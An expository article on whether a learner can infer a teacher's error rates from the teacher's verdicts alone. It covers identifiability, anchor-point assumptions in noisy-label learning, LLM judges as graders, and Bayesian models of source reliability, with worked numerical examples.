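# Whether a Learner Can Identify Its Teacher's Reliability from the Teacher's Own Signals

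## What does it mean to identify a teacher's reliability?

Identifying a teacher's reliability means working out, from the teacher's answers, how often and in what way those answers are wrong. A teacher is any source whose answers, labels, ratings or choices a learner learns from, such as a schoolteacher, a newspaper, a panel of radiologists or a program that grades other programs. Each output the learner observes is a signal. The problem is primarily statistical, but economists, psychologists, machine-learning researchers and philosophers of testimony also study versions of it.

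A learner receives 10,000 statements about chemistry, each judged "true" or "false" by the same teacher. The learner knows no chemistry and never sees an answer key. It therefore knows neither the content (what is true about the matters the teacher speaks about) nor the teacher's reliability (how the verdicts depend on that truth). *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people learn which news sources to believe, calls this a dual learning problem.

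The learner could easily infer either the teacher's reliability or the correct answers if it had the other. With an answer key, it can estimate reliability by counting. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this for language models that grade other models' answers. It splits a small set of answers with trustworthy labels into correct and incorrect ones, then computes the share of each group that the grader passed. Inferring the answers from known reliability is almost as simple. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes how to use Bayes' rule to find each item's most probable label from the labelers' error rates and the frequency of each class.

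The experiment by Schulz and colleagues shows that the same report can support opposite conclusions, depending on those rates. Participants had to decide which of two policies, blue or green, was better for an imaginary planet. Beforehand, each policy was equally likely to be better. A news station told them which policy each of its five experts endorsed. Suppose that three of the five endorse blue. If each expert picks the better policy 75% of the time, Bayes' rule puts the chance that blue is better at 75%. But suppose the station leans towards blue, so that each expert endorses blue 90% of the time when blue is better and 50% of the time when it is not. Three endorsements are then surprisingly few if blue is better, so the chance that it is better falls to about 19%.

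When the true labels and the workers' error rates are both unknown, estimating either one requires the other. A common statistical procedure, the expectation-maximisation algorithm, tries to solve this by guessing the true labels, computing error rates from the guess, using those rates to improve the guess, and repeating. According to *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017), when each item has only one label, this procedure estimates that every worker is perfect. The only available guess at the true label is then the worker's own label, so the worker always agrees with it.

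### Reliability as two error rates

Two numbers describe a teacher's reliability when it gives true/false verdicts. Let *a* be the chance that the teacher calls a false statement true, and *b* the chance that it calls a true statement true. A perfect teacher has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, one that flips a coin has *a* = *b* = 0.5, and one that is always wrong has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses the same pair for medical and crowdsourced annotators. A third number, *m*, is the share of statements that are true, which is a property of the content rather than the teacher.

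The percentage of verdicts that are right is not an adequate substitute for the pair. For example, suppose a lenient teacher and a strict one each judge the same 1,000 statements, 500 of them true.

| | Lenient teacher | Strict teacher |
|---|---|---|
| *a* (says "true" of a falsehood) | 0.20 | 0 |
| *b* (says "true" of a truth) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Truths marked "true" | 500 | 400 |
| Falsehoods marked "true" | 100 | 0 |
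| Verdicts that are right | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that a "true" is right | 83% | 100% |
| Chance that a "false" is right | 100% | 83% |

Both teachers score 90%, but a learner should treat their verdicts differently. It can rely on every "false" from the lenient teacher and every "true" from the strict one. The score also depends on how many of the statements are true. If only 100 of the 1,000 were true, the lenient teacher would score 82% and the strict one 98%, even though neither had changed how it judges statements.

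Real graders can be this lopsided. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 decide whether short science answers contained each of ten checklist points. Zhu had built the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The model got 4.72% of verdicts wrong, and nearly all of these errors were too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

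Relying on a single figure can even lead to choosing the wrong grader. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges on 1,000 model responses, 83 of which violated a safety rule. The judge with the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, missed 36 of the violations, while the other missed 20. The paper proposes a different single figure, equivalent to the difference *b* − *a*. This suits the paper's purpose, which is to choose a judge for comparing the rates of some behaviour across models. But a learner can't use it to work out how far to trust a particular verdict, because *b* − *a* is 0.8 for both the lenient and the strict teacher.

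Even the pair *a* and *b* is an average over questions. If a teacher is much more reliable on acids than on polymers, its overall *a* and *b* depend on how many of the questions are about polymers. Similarly, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the error rates of an automated judge of AI agents can depend on the records it reads, so an evaluator cannot in general measure them on one agent and apply them to another.

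"Reliability" has an older, competing meaning in measurement theory, where it stands for consistency. An instrument can therefore be reliable without being valid, as *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) notes. A clock that is always ten minutes fast is reliable in this sense, but judged by its error rate, it is a faulty teacher.

### Noise and systematic error

Noise is error that varies from one answer to the next without a pattern. Systematic error, or bias, recurs in the same way on the same kind of question. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, explain the difference using four teams that each fire five shots at a target. Team A's shots cluster on the bull's-eye. Team B's cluster just as tightly, but off to one side, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Team C's are scattered around the centre, and Team D's are both scattered and off to one side.

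From the back of the targets, we can see the holes but not the bull's-eye. We can still see that the shots of Teams C and D are scattered, but we can't tell Team A from Team B, because both left a tight cluster and we can't see how far each cluster is from the centre. A learner without an answer key has the same problem, since it can see how much a teacher's signals scatter but not how far they are, on average, from the truth.

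The learner with 10,000 chemistry verdicts is worse off in one respect, because it has only one verdict per statement and so can't see any scatter. To see the noise of one teacher, it would need several answers from that teacher to the same question. Kahneman and colleagues are mostly interested in noise between people, as when several doctors give one patient different diagnoses, but they also give an example of noise within one person. When software developers estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, their two estimates differed by 71% on average. If the learner asked about a single statement ten times and heard "true" eight times, it would know that the teacher wavers, but not whether the eight answers or the two are the mistakes.

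The rates *a* and *b* do not by themselves distinguish random errors from systematic ones. The lenient teacher, who accepts a fifth of all falsehoods, may slip at random, on a different fifth each time, or may have learned from a bad textbook and accept every falsehood about metals. The rates are the same in both cases, but when the learner asks repeatedly, random slips tend to average out, while the textbook's errors recur every time. Zhu found errors clustered in the second way, with five of 130 checklist points accounting for 25 of the model's 85 mistakes.

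### Identification, equivalence and anchors

More data usually reduces uncertainty, but whether it helps here depends on whether the problem is one of identification or estimation. As Hanada and Futami distinguish them, identification concerns whether two different sets of parameter values could produce the same distribution of the available data, while estimation concerns how accurately one can recover, from a finite sample, values that the distribution does determine. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics, stresses that identification logically comes first. To study it, researchers suppose they have the entire population from which the data come, with no sampling error, and ask whether they would then know the quantity of interest.

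A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observable data uniquely determines it, so that unlimited data would reveal it. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) starts from the formal version of this definition, in which each possible value θ of the unknowns implies a distribution P<sub>θ</sub> of the data, and θ is identifiable if different values always imply different distributions. For the chemistry learner, θ consists of *a*, *b* and *m*.

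Two accounts are observationally equivalent if they predict the same data. The lenient teacher in the table marked 600 of 1,000 statements "true". On one account, half the statements are true, and the teacher accepts all of those and a fifth of the false ones. On another, 600 statements are true and the teacher makes no mistakes. With 1,000 verdicts, the learner can estimate the long-run share of "true" verdicts to within about three percentage points of 60%, and with 100,000, to within about 0.3 points. The extra verdicts don't help the learner choose between the accounts, because both predict 60%. These are two of a continuum of accounts that fit a single teacher's verdicts.

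Economists have faced the same problem. Lewbel traces its recognition to Philip Wright, who saw in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upwards, was actually a supply curve. Demand had shifted from year to year while supply stayed fixed, so the recorded prices and quantities traced out the supply curve. Price and quantity depend on two unknown curves, much as a verdict depends on both the truth and the teacher's habits, and more years of sales figures won't necessarily separate them. A variable known to shift only one of the curves can. Income, for example, may shift demand without affecting supply.

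Even when identification fails, the learner can usually rule out some possibilities. The record of 60% "true" verdicts is incompatible with a perfect teacher in a world where 30% of the statements are true, so the learner can rule out that combination. Lewbel and other econometricians call the remaining possibilities the identified set. It contains all values observationally equivalent to the true one, and is sometimes small enough to be useful.

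To shrink the set of equivalent accounts, the learner needs an anchor, which is information or an assumption that rules out some of them and is not derived from the teacher's signals. Even a modest assumption can serve. Exchanging "true" and "false" throughout the content, and swapping *a* and *b* to match, leaves the predicted verdicts the same. The assumption that the teacher is right more often than wrong, known as orientation, excludes one account from each such pair but does not narrow the set further. *BayesPath* (2026), a system for reading pathology slides, faces the same ambiguity with more than two values. A model votes several times on which organ a slide shows, and the votes alone could determine its pattern of confusions only up to a reshuffling of the organ names. BayesPath fixes the names using a prior belief drawn from a scan of each slide.

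Checked answers can serve as an anchor too. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to classify code comments, then estimated the true categories and both models' error rates together, with 400 human labels to set the starting values. The procedure also assumed that each model was more often right than wrong. Starting values are a weaker anchor than they may appear. When several sets of estimates fit the data equally well, the starting values can determine which set the algorithm reports, and the quality of the fit does not show whether those values were wrong.

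A learner needs some anchor to identify its teacher's reliability. Schulz and colleagues state that learning about news sources likewise requires at least some outside feedback or additional knowledge. A false anchor is hard to detect because the account it leads the learner to choose may fit the teacher's signals exactly as well as the true account does.

### Detecting, measuring and locating error

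How strong an anchor has to be depends on what the learner is trying to find out. The easiest goal is to detect that the teacher makes some errors. If the chemistry teacher marks both "no noble gas forms compounds" and "xenon, a noble gas, forms compounds with fluorine" as true, the learner can tell by logic alone that at least one verdict is wrong.

Measuring the rate of error takes more evidence, because one contradiction is compatible with a single slip in 10,000 verdicts and with thousands of them. A learner that knows the rates *a* and *b* can correct totals. If the teacher calls a share *q* of the statements true, the share that is actually true is *m* = (*q* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*). For the lenient teacher, this gives the correct share, (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

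Locating the wrong answers is harder still. A learner that knew the lenient teacher's rates exactly would know that 100 of the 600 statements marked "true" are false, but the rates give each of the 600 the same one-in-six chance of being false. To pick out the 100, the learner would need information about individual statements, and if it could identify them all, it would have the answer key. A method that measures the rates correctly can therefore leave a learner unable to tell which of its beliefs are mistaken.

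This matters for AI systems because developers train language models partly on ratings from people and other models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes the related practice of evaluation, where language models replace human annotators. These judges err systematically, for instance by favouring an answer because of its position, yet most existing pipelines either treat their verdicts as ground truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections. Collot and colleagues note that measurements made with these judges inform decisions about which models to release. Training adds a further complication, because a model learns what a good answer looks like partly from the ratings it would have to assess. If the raters consistently reward an error, the model may come to share it, and its agreement with them is then poor evidence that they are right.

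## Why do one teacher's answers fit many accounts of the truth?

With enough verdicts, the chemistry learner can know one number precisely: *q*, the share of statements that the teacher calls true. A "true" verdict can arise in two ways. Either the statement is true and the teacher accepts it, or the statement is false and the teacher accepts it anyway. True statements make up a share *m* of the total, and the teacher accepts a share *b* of them, so they contribute *bm* to *q*. False statements make up the remaining 1 − *m*, and the teacher accepts a share *a* of those, which contributes *a*(1 − *m*). Adding the two contributions gives

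*q* = *bm* + *a*(1 − *m*) = *a* + (*b* − *a*)*m*.

The learner observes *q* and tries to infer *a*, *b* and *m*, but one equation can't determine three unknowns. If the teacher calls 60% of the statements true, every row of this table fits equally well.

| Account | *a* | *b* | *m* | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 100% |
| Lenient teacher | 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 90% |
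| Strict teacher | 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 85% |
| Teacher who ignores the truth | 0.6 | 0.6 | anything | 40% to 60% |

The accounts differ about chemistry as well as about the teacher, since the share of true statements could be a half, three quarters or anything else. Infinitely many other accounts also fit, because for any *a* below 0.6 and any *b* above it, setting *m* = (0.6 − *a*)/(*b* − *a*) makes the equation hold.

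Each account also has a mirror image, which swaps true and false and so turns *m* into 1 − *m*. The mirror image of the perfect teacher is a teacher who is always wrong (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) in a world where 40% of the statements are true, and who also says "true" 60% of the time. For the lenient teacher, the mirror image has *a* = 1, *b* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.5. People's choices raise a similar problem, because someone who always picks the best option can behave exactly like someone with opposite wishes who always picks the worst.

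Researchers usually write the orientation assumption as *a* < *b*, meaning that the teacher is more likely to say "true" of a truth than of a falsehood. A teacher can violate this assumption and still be right on most statements. If 90% of the statements are true, a teacher who accepts every falsehood and 90% of the truths is right 81% of the time, even though *a* is greater than *b*. Whether we assume *a* < *b* or that the teacher is right on most statements, the perfect, lenient and strict teachers in the table all remain possible.

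### Sorting the questions by kind

The overall share *q* ignores the topic of each statement, which the learner can see. Suppose the teacher says "true" to 80% of the statements about acids and 30% of those about polymers, and its error rates are the same for both topics. Then the share of statements that are actually true must differ between the topics.

This still does not identify the teacher. A perfect teacher fits the figures if 80% of the acid statements and 30% of the polymer statements are true. A teacher with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.9 fits them too, if the shares are about 86% and 14%, because (0.8 − 0.2)/0.7 ≈ 0.86 and (0.3 − 0.2)/0.7 ≈ 0.14. The learner now has two equations, but it has four unknowns: *a*, *b* and a share of truths for each topic. Adding a third topic adds one equation and one more unknown. With a hundred topics, there are 100 equations and 102 unknowns, so the learner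 never catches up. (A second teacher who answers the same questions changes this count.)

Hanada and Futami prove a general version of this result for a single annotator. Each question comes with a score *z* between 0 and 1, such as a computer model's estimate of the chance that the statement is true. The learner sees the score and the annotator's verdict. Let *q*(*z*) be the share of "true" verdicts among questions with score *z*. If the annotator's error rates do not vary with the score, and *q*(*z*) stays at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1, then a continuum of combinations of error rates and content, all with *a* < *b*, predict exactly the same scores and verdicts.

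The proof constructs these combinations by choosing any *a*′ smaller than every *q*(*z*) and any *b*′ larger than every *q*(*z*), then defining *m*′(*z*) = (*q*(*z*) − *a*′)/(*b*′ − *a*′). Since *q*(*z*) lies between *a*′ and *b*′, *m*′(*z*) lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the share of true statements at score *z*. In a world with those shares, an annotator with rates *a*′ and *b*′ says "true" with probability *a*′ + (*b*′ − *a*′)*m*′(*z*), which equals *q*(*z*).

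The paper's numerical example shows that a learner that can't tell how reliable its teacher is also can't reliably use the teacher's verdicts to evaluate anyone else. The scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *q*(*z*) = 0.35 + 0.3*z*. On one account, *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.8 and the share of truths at each score is 0.25 + 0.5*z*. On another, *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.9 and the share is 0.3125 + 0.375*z*. Suppose the learner uses the verdicts to judge the computer model by measuring the average gap between a score and the share of statements with that score that are true. The gap is 0.125 on the first account and about 0.156 on the second. If the learner assumed the annotator was perfect, it would get 0.175.

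The condition on *q*(*z*) excludes, for example, a teacher who accepts every statement about acids and rejects every statement about polymers. If the teacher's error rates are the same for both topics and *a* < *b*, accepting no polymer statements implies that *a* = 0, and accepting all acid statements implies that *b* = 1. The learner would have to conclude that the teacher is perfect on these topics and all others. But a dogmatic teacher who believes anything about acids and nothing about polymers would produce the same verdicts. The learner would conclude that the teacher is perfect only because it assumed constant error rates, which it has not confirmed from the verdicts.

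### What the verdicts rule out

If error rates are constant, even less extreme verdicts limit what the rates can be. A topic's share of "true" verdicts is an average of *a* and *b*, weighted by the topic's shares of false and true statements, so it lies between them. So *a* is at most the lowest share of "true" verdicts for any topic, and *b* is at least the highest. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, prove the equivalent bounds for data labels that are wrong with fixed probabilities.

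For the acids and polymers, this means that *a* is at most 0.3 and *b* at least 0.8. If 60% of the statements are about acids, the overall share of "true" verdicts is still 60%, and from that figure alone we could conclude only that *a* is at most 0.6 and *b* at least 0.6. Sorting by topic therefore rules out much of the original set of accounts, including the one in which the teacher ignores the truth.

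The learner also finds out that the acid statements are true more often than the polymer statements, though it can't tell exactly how often each kind is true. Whichever of the remaining accounts is correct, between 71% and 100% of the acid statements are true, and between 0% and 37.5% of the polymer statements. The difference between the two shares is 0.5/(*b* − *a*), which is at least 50 percentage points because *b* − *a* cannot exceed 1.

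This holds more generally. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) shows that if errors are random within each class and satisfy orientation, ranking cases by how strongly the faulty labels favour one class gives the same order as the true labels would. But the learner doesn't know where to divide the ranking, because that depends on the unknown error rates. It may therefore know that one statement is more likely to be true than another without knowing whether either is more likely true than false.

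When a teacher can give more than two answers, as when it sorts photographs into ten categories, each true category has its own distribution of answers. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that a set of error rates fits the data whenever every observed distribution of answers is a mixture of these category distributions. With two answers, this means that every observed share must lie between *a* and *b*.

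These bounds apply to long-run shares. In a small sample, the lowest share may be low by chance. If the teacher says "true" to 30% of the polymer statements and the learner randomly divides 1,000 of them into 100 groups of ten, about three groups will contain no "true" verdicts. A learner that treated the share in any one of those groups as a long-run share would conclude that *a* = 0.

### When error rates depend on the question

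Real teachers are rarely equally reliable on every question. In Zhu's experiment, for example, a few checklist points accounted for a large share of the language model's mistakes. So suppose each question *x* has its own error rates, *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*).

If every statement is definitely true or definitely false, only one of those two rates affects what the learner sees for each statement. The chance of a "true" verdict is *b*(*x*) for a true statement and *a*(*x*) for a false one. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) includes a proof of the general point that when each input has a single correct label, the distribution of faulty labels for that input is the labeler's pattern of responses to it.

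If the learner can assume any error rate for the teacher, it can label each statement true or false however it likes and still account for the teacher's verdicts. For 10,000 statements, there are 2<sup>10,000</sup> ways to assign truth values, and each one fits a teacher who errs on exactly the statements where the assignment and the verdict differ. Suppose the teacher accepts every statement in a chapter on metals. The chapter may be correct, or all of it may be false and the teacher may have learned from a bad textbook.

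Orientation no longer narrows the possibilities much either. Suppose the teacher says "true" to a particular statement only 10% of the time. The learner can still suppose that the statement is true, with *b*(*x*) = 0.1 and *a*(*x*) = 0.05. Nothing contradicts this, because the learner never sees how the teacher would have treated the statement had it been false. Requiring the teacher to be right on more than half of the 10,000 statements excludes about half of the possible assignments, which leaves roughly 2<sup>9,999</sup>. A much stronger requirement would be that the teacher is right more often than wrong on each question. The learner could then ask every question many times and accept the majority answer. But this assumes that the teacher is never consistently wrong about a question, which rules out most of the systematic error the learner was trying to find.

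*Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) gives a different explanation for the failure, which is that a process that produces errors can be split into two steps and the result of the first treated as the truth. For example, a teacher might repeat a flawed textbook with occasional slips. Its errors include both the textbook's mistakes and its own slips when measured against the world, but only the slips when measured against the textbook. The teacher's answers are the same under both descriptions, so they can't show whether the learner has recovered the facts or just the contents of the textbook.

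The problem also arises in training machine-learning models. In *Integrated Weak Learning*, Hayes, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimate the correct labels together with the error patterns of the sources that supplied faulty ones. They warn that if a source's error pattern can vary freely with the question, the fitted pattern may stop depending on the truth. The model would then account for each label using the question alone, and the labels would provide no information about the correct answers. Their simplest remedy is to use the same error rates for every question. A more flexible version uses a neural network to give similar questions similar error rates.

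Hayes and colleagues note that even when error rates are constant, the faulty labels alone can't guarantee that the model recovers the truth if those rates are unknown. The flexible version worked well in their experiments, but they acknowledge that it could in principle learn to ignore the truth.

### Assuming that some answers are certain

Menon, Van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, conclude that one can estimate the error rates from the faulty labels alone. This is consistent with the results above because their method adds an assumption about the content, namely that the answers to some questions are certain or nearly certain.

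Researchers who study noisy labels call such questions anchor points. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) defines an anchor point for a class as a case that belongs to that class with probability one or close to one. If all statements of some kind are false, every "true" verdict on them is an error, so the share of "true" verdicts equals *a*. If all statements of another kind are true, the share of "true" verdicts on them equals *b*.

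If error rates are constant, the learner doesn't need to know which kind of statement is all false and which is all true. No kind can have a share below *a*, and a kind whose statements are all false has a share of exactly *a*, so *a* is the lowest share the learner observes. By the same reasoning, *b* is the highest. Liu and Tao use this to turn their bounds into estimates. For the chemistry teacher, the estimates would be *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.8, which imply that all the acid statements are true and all the polymer statements are false.

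Blanchard and colleagues state the assumption in a different form, called mutual irreducibility. It requires that the mix of true statements contain no proportion of the mix of false statements, and vice versa. Suppose the false statements are half about acids and half about polymers, while 80 of every 100 true statements are about acids and 20 are about polymers. Those 100 true statements can be divided into 40 with the same half-and-half mix as the false ones, plus 60 about acids. The true mix therefore contains a proportion of the false mix, and the condition fails because both topics include some true statements.

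The paper proves that mutual irreducibility holds exactly when the chance of a "true" answer ranges from 0 to 1 across questions, though it need not reach either limit. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve in each of two classes, with the same width but different centres. The condition holds because measurements far enough to one side make one class practically certain, and measurements far enough to the other side make the other class practically certain. If one curve is wider, the condition fails because the wider curve dominates at both extremes, so no measurement makes the narrower class certain.

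Exactly one of the oriented accounts that fit a given set of labels satisfies this condition. Blanchard and colleagues prove that such an account always exists as long as the cases labelled "true" and those labelled "false" have different distributions. This makes the condition useful for estimation, but it also means the learner can never refute it from the labels. Even if no answers are really certain, the learner will find an account that fits the labels perfectly and on which some answers are certain.

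Of all the oriented accounts, the selected one also has the highest total when we add the share of wrong labels among the "true" verdicts to the share among the "false" ones. In the chemistry example, it implies that 24% of the teacher's verdicts are wrong, although a perfect teacher could have given the same verdicts. Assuming that some answers are certain therefore means attributing as much of the uncertainty as possible to the teacher rather than to the content.

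Blanchard and colleagues argue for preferring this account. They consider procedures that take any two distinct observed distributions and return an estimate of the true ones. They also require that the procedure treat the two classes alike, that its estimated error rates change continuously as the real ones change, and that it still recover distributions it would return unchanged after a little error is added to them. Only the procedure based on mutual irreducibility satisfies all these requirements. Simply believing the teacher fails the last one, because that procedure would return the slightly corrupted distributions as the true ones. These are good reasons to choose the procedure based on mutual irreducibility if one must use the same procedure for every problem, but they aren't evidence that any particular teacher is as unreliable as it implies.

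### When certain answers are a reasonable assumption

Liu and Tao argue that the assumption is easy to satisfy in classification, because cases far from the boundary between two classes often almost certainly belong to one of them. This is plausible for handwritten digits, since many 3s could not be mistaken for an 8. But even when the assumption is reasonable, estimates from limited data can be inaccurate. Blanchard and colleagues tested two methods that rely on it by mixing 3s and 8s so that 10% of the labels in one group and 25% in the other were wrong. Their main method estimated these proportions at 13% and 26%, while an alternative based on the highest and lowest estimated probabilities gave 11% and 6%. Blanchard and colleagues note that other researchers have had more success with the alternative.

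The paper's main application, in nuclear physics, has no set of known correct labels. Detectors for nuclear materials register both neutrons and gamma rays, and a pure sample of either is very hard to obtain. The researchers labelled particles by travel time, since gamma rays move at the speed of light and neutrons are slower, but background radiation puts some particles in the wrong group. Their main method estimated that 1% of the particles labelled as gamma rays and 6.4% of those labelled as neutrons were wrong. This agrees with what physicists know about the background, which contains more gamma rays than neutrons and so should cause more gamma rays to be labelled as neutrons than the reverse. The alternative method estimated 1.5% and 0.07%, the opposite of the expected pattern, and the evidence against it came from knowledge of physics rather than from the labels.

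The assumption is much less plausible for the chemistry topics, because a statement's topic doesn't settle whether it is true. Suppose the teacher is perfect, and 80% of the acid statements and 30% of the polymer statements are true. A learner that made the assumption would conclude that every acid statement is true and every polymer statement is false. It would then wrongly overrule 24% of the teacher's verdicts.

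Describing the questions in more detail solves this problem, because each chemistry statement, given its full wording, is either true or false, so its answer is certain. But the teacher probably makes fewer errors on the most obvious statements. Suppose it accepts every true statement, 1% of obvious falsehoods and 30% of subtle ones. The learner would estimate *a* at 1% from the obvious cases and apply that rate to every statement. If a set of subtle statements were all false, the learner would see "true" verdicts on 30% of them and conclude that about 29% were true.

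Researchers have proposed several ways to relax the assumption. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* calls the need for given anchor points "a bit strong" and warns that methods relying on them estimate error rates inaccurately when there are none. According to *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), a shortage of usable anchor points can limit the learner even if it knows the observed label probabilities exactly. The paper instead assumes that very similar cases share a true label. *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) allows error rates to vary between cases, but requires each case's error pattern to be a blend of a few basic patterns. For example, a teacher's error rates on a question about acidic polymers might be a mixture of its rates on acids and on polymers. The method still uses anchor points to estimate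 the basic patterns.

All of these assumptions need support from outside the teacher's verdicts. Suppose that every statement about metals is false, but the bad textbook has led the teacher to call 95% of them true, a higher share than for any other topic. A learner that assumes the topic with the highest share of "true" verdicts contains only true statements would conclude that the metal statements are all true and that the teacher recognises 95% of truths. It would then use this figure to interpret the verdicts on every other topic. If the learner knew from another source that the metal statements were false, it could infer from the same verdicts that the teacher is wrong about metals 95% of the time.

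## What does a Bayesian learner come to believe about an uncertain teacher?

A Bayesian learner can divide its confidence among all the accounts that fit its teacher's verdicts. It starts with a prior, which assigns each account a probability before any verdicts arrive. It then multiplies each probability by how likely the observed verdicts would be if that account were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When two accounts predict the same verdicts, the learner multiplies both by the same number, so the ratio between them stays where the prior set it. If the chemistry learner initially considers the lenient teacher twice as likely as the perfect one, it will still do so after any number of verdicts.

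### Updating on the statement and the teacher together

The prior also affects how a learner interprets a single answer. Suppose the learner gives a statement a 10% chance of being true, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the teacher is always right and a 40% chance that the teacher answers as if by flipping a coin. The teacher then says that the statement is true. In 1,000 situations like this one, we would expect the following:

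| Situation | Cases | Cases in which the teacher says "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Statement true, teacher always right | 60 | 60 |
| Statement true, teacher random | 40 | 20 |
| Statement false, teacher always right | 540 | 0 |
| Statement false, teacher random | 360 | 180 |

The teacher says "true" in 260 cases. The statement is true in 80 of these, so the learner's belief in it rises from 10% to 31%. But only 60 of the 260 cases involve a teacher who is always right, so the learner's trust falls from 60% to 23%. The learner therefore gives the teacher's next report less weight. If the teacher asserts an unrelated statement that the learner also considers 10% likely, the learner's belief in it rises only to 15%, because this report multiplies the odds by 1.6, whereas the first multiplied them by 4.

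The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed this model in 2003. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare it with its main rival. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a teacher either makes no mistakes (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) or pays no attention to the truth (*a* = *b*). If *h* is the learner's belief in the statement, *r* is its trust and *a* is the chance that a random teacher says "true", then after a "true" report

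new belief = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / [*h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)*a*]

new trust = *hr* / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*].

Trust rises if *h* is greater than *a* and falls if it is smaller. If the alternative is a teacher who flips a coin, any claim that the learner considers less than 50% likely lowers its trust. If a random teacher would say "true" 90% of the time, hearing "true" about a statement that the learner considers 80% likely also lowers trust, because the learner expects a reliable teacher to call that statement true with only 80% probability.

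In this model, repeated answers can convince the learner of a statement it first thought unlikely. If the teacher answers "true" five times to the statement that began at 10%, the learner ends up believing it at 84% and trusting the teacher at 83%, because a teacher who answers by coin flip has only a 1 in 32 chance of saying "true" all five times. A teacher who learned from a bad textbook would also give the same answer five times, but the model doesn't include such a teacher, so the learner takes consistency as a sign of truth. If the teacher instead calls the same statement true once and false once, it can't be the kind that is always right, so trust falls to zero and belief returns to 10%.

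### A teacher that may be systematically wrong

Erik Olsson's 2011 model allows for teachers that are wrong more often than right. The learner considers every possible value of *x*, the chance that the teacher is right, from 0 (a consistent liar) to 1. This chance is the same for true and false statements, so *a* = 1 − *b*, and the model still excludes the lenient teacher. After a "true" report, the learner multiplies the probability of each *x* by *xh* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *h*), the chance that such a teacher gives that report. It updates its belief in the statement using its average value of *x*.

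In their simulations, Merdes and colleagues start the learner with a slight lean towards believing the teacher is reliable, so its average *x* is two thirds. Suppose the learner has no opinion about a statement and the teacher keeps saying "true".

| "True" reports so far | Belief that the statement is true | Trust (average *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% |
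| 3 | 90% | 75% |

The first report leaves trust unchanged because the learner had no expectation to compare it with. But it makes the statement seem more likely, so the second report agrees with what the learner now expects, and trust begins to rise. If the statement is false and the teacher is a consistent liar, the learner hears the same three reports and arrives at the same numbers. The learner's initial trust determines which of these mirror-image accounts it favors.

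Merdes and colleagues simulated this learner and a Bovens–Hartmann learner. In each run, a source reported ten times on a single statement, with a fixed chance of being right each time. They varied both that chance and the share of statements that were true from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. For comparison, they included a learner that never changed its trust and one that knew the source's reliability.

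Both learners that updated their trust had average errors close to those of the learner with fixed trust, and none of the three coped with sources that were usually wrong. Olsson's learner never identified a liar, even though liars are among the possibilities it considers. Starting with trust of exactly 50% would not help, because a learner that is neutral about both the statement and the teacher never updates its belief about either. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, had already identified conditions in which no strategy for judging the quality of evidence helps.

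The learners did somewhat better when they knew what share of the statements was true and used it as their initial belief. When nearly all or nearly none of the statements were true, the Olsson learner's average trust came close to the source's real reliability. But its beliefs improved only modestly, and they got worse when the source was also highly reliable. Merdes and colleagues found that the updating learners relied so heavily on their expectations in these cases that they almost ignored the reports.

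A learner of this kind can even come to distrust a source that is always right. This can happen when 95% of the statements on a topic are true, but the one being considered is false and the source correctly denies it every time.

| Denials so far | Belief that the statement is true | Trust (average *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 67% |
| 1 | 90.5% | 52% |
| 2 | 89.6% | 43% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 37% |

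After two denials, the learner thinks the source is wrong more often than right. It therefore treats the third denial and every later one as evidence for the statement, and becomes more confident in the statement, which is false. By contrast, a second learner that started with the same trust in the source but no opinion about the statement would be 80% sure the statement was false after two denials and 90% sure after three.

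The mistake comes from a shortcut in the calculation. After each report, the simulated learner updates its belief and its trust, then treats them as independent when the next report arrives. But the first denial has linked them, because the source is probably reliable if the statement is false and probably unreliable if it is true. A learner that kept track of this link would reach even odds after 18 denials and grow more confident of the truth with each further denial. Merdes and colleagues consider the exact calculation correct, but they think real learners can hardly avoid the shortcut, since they can't foresee what a source will later report.

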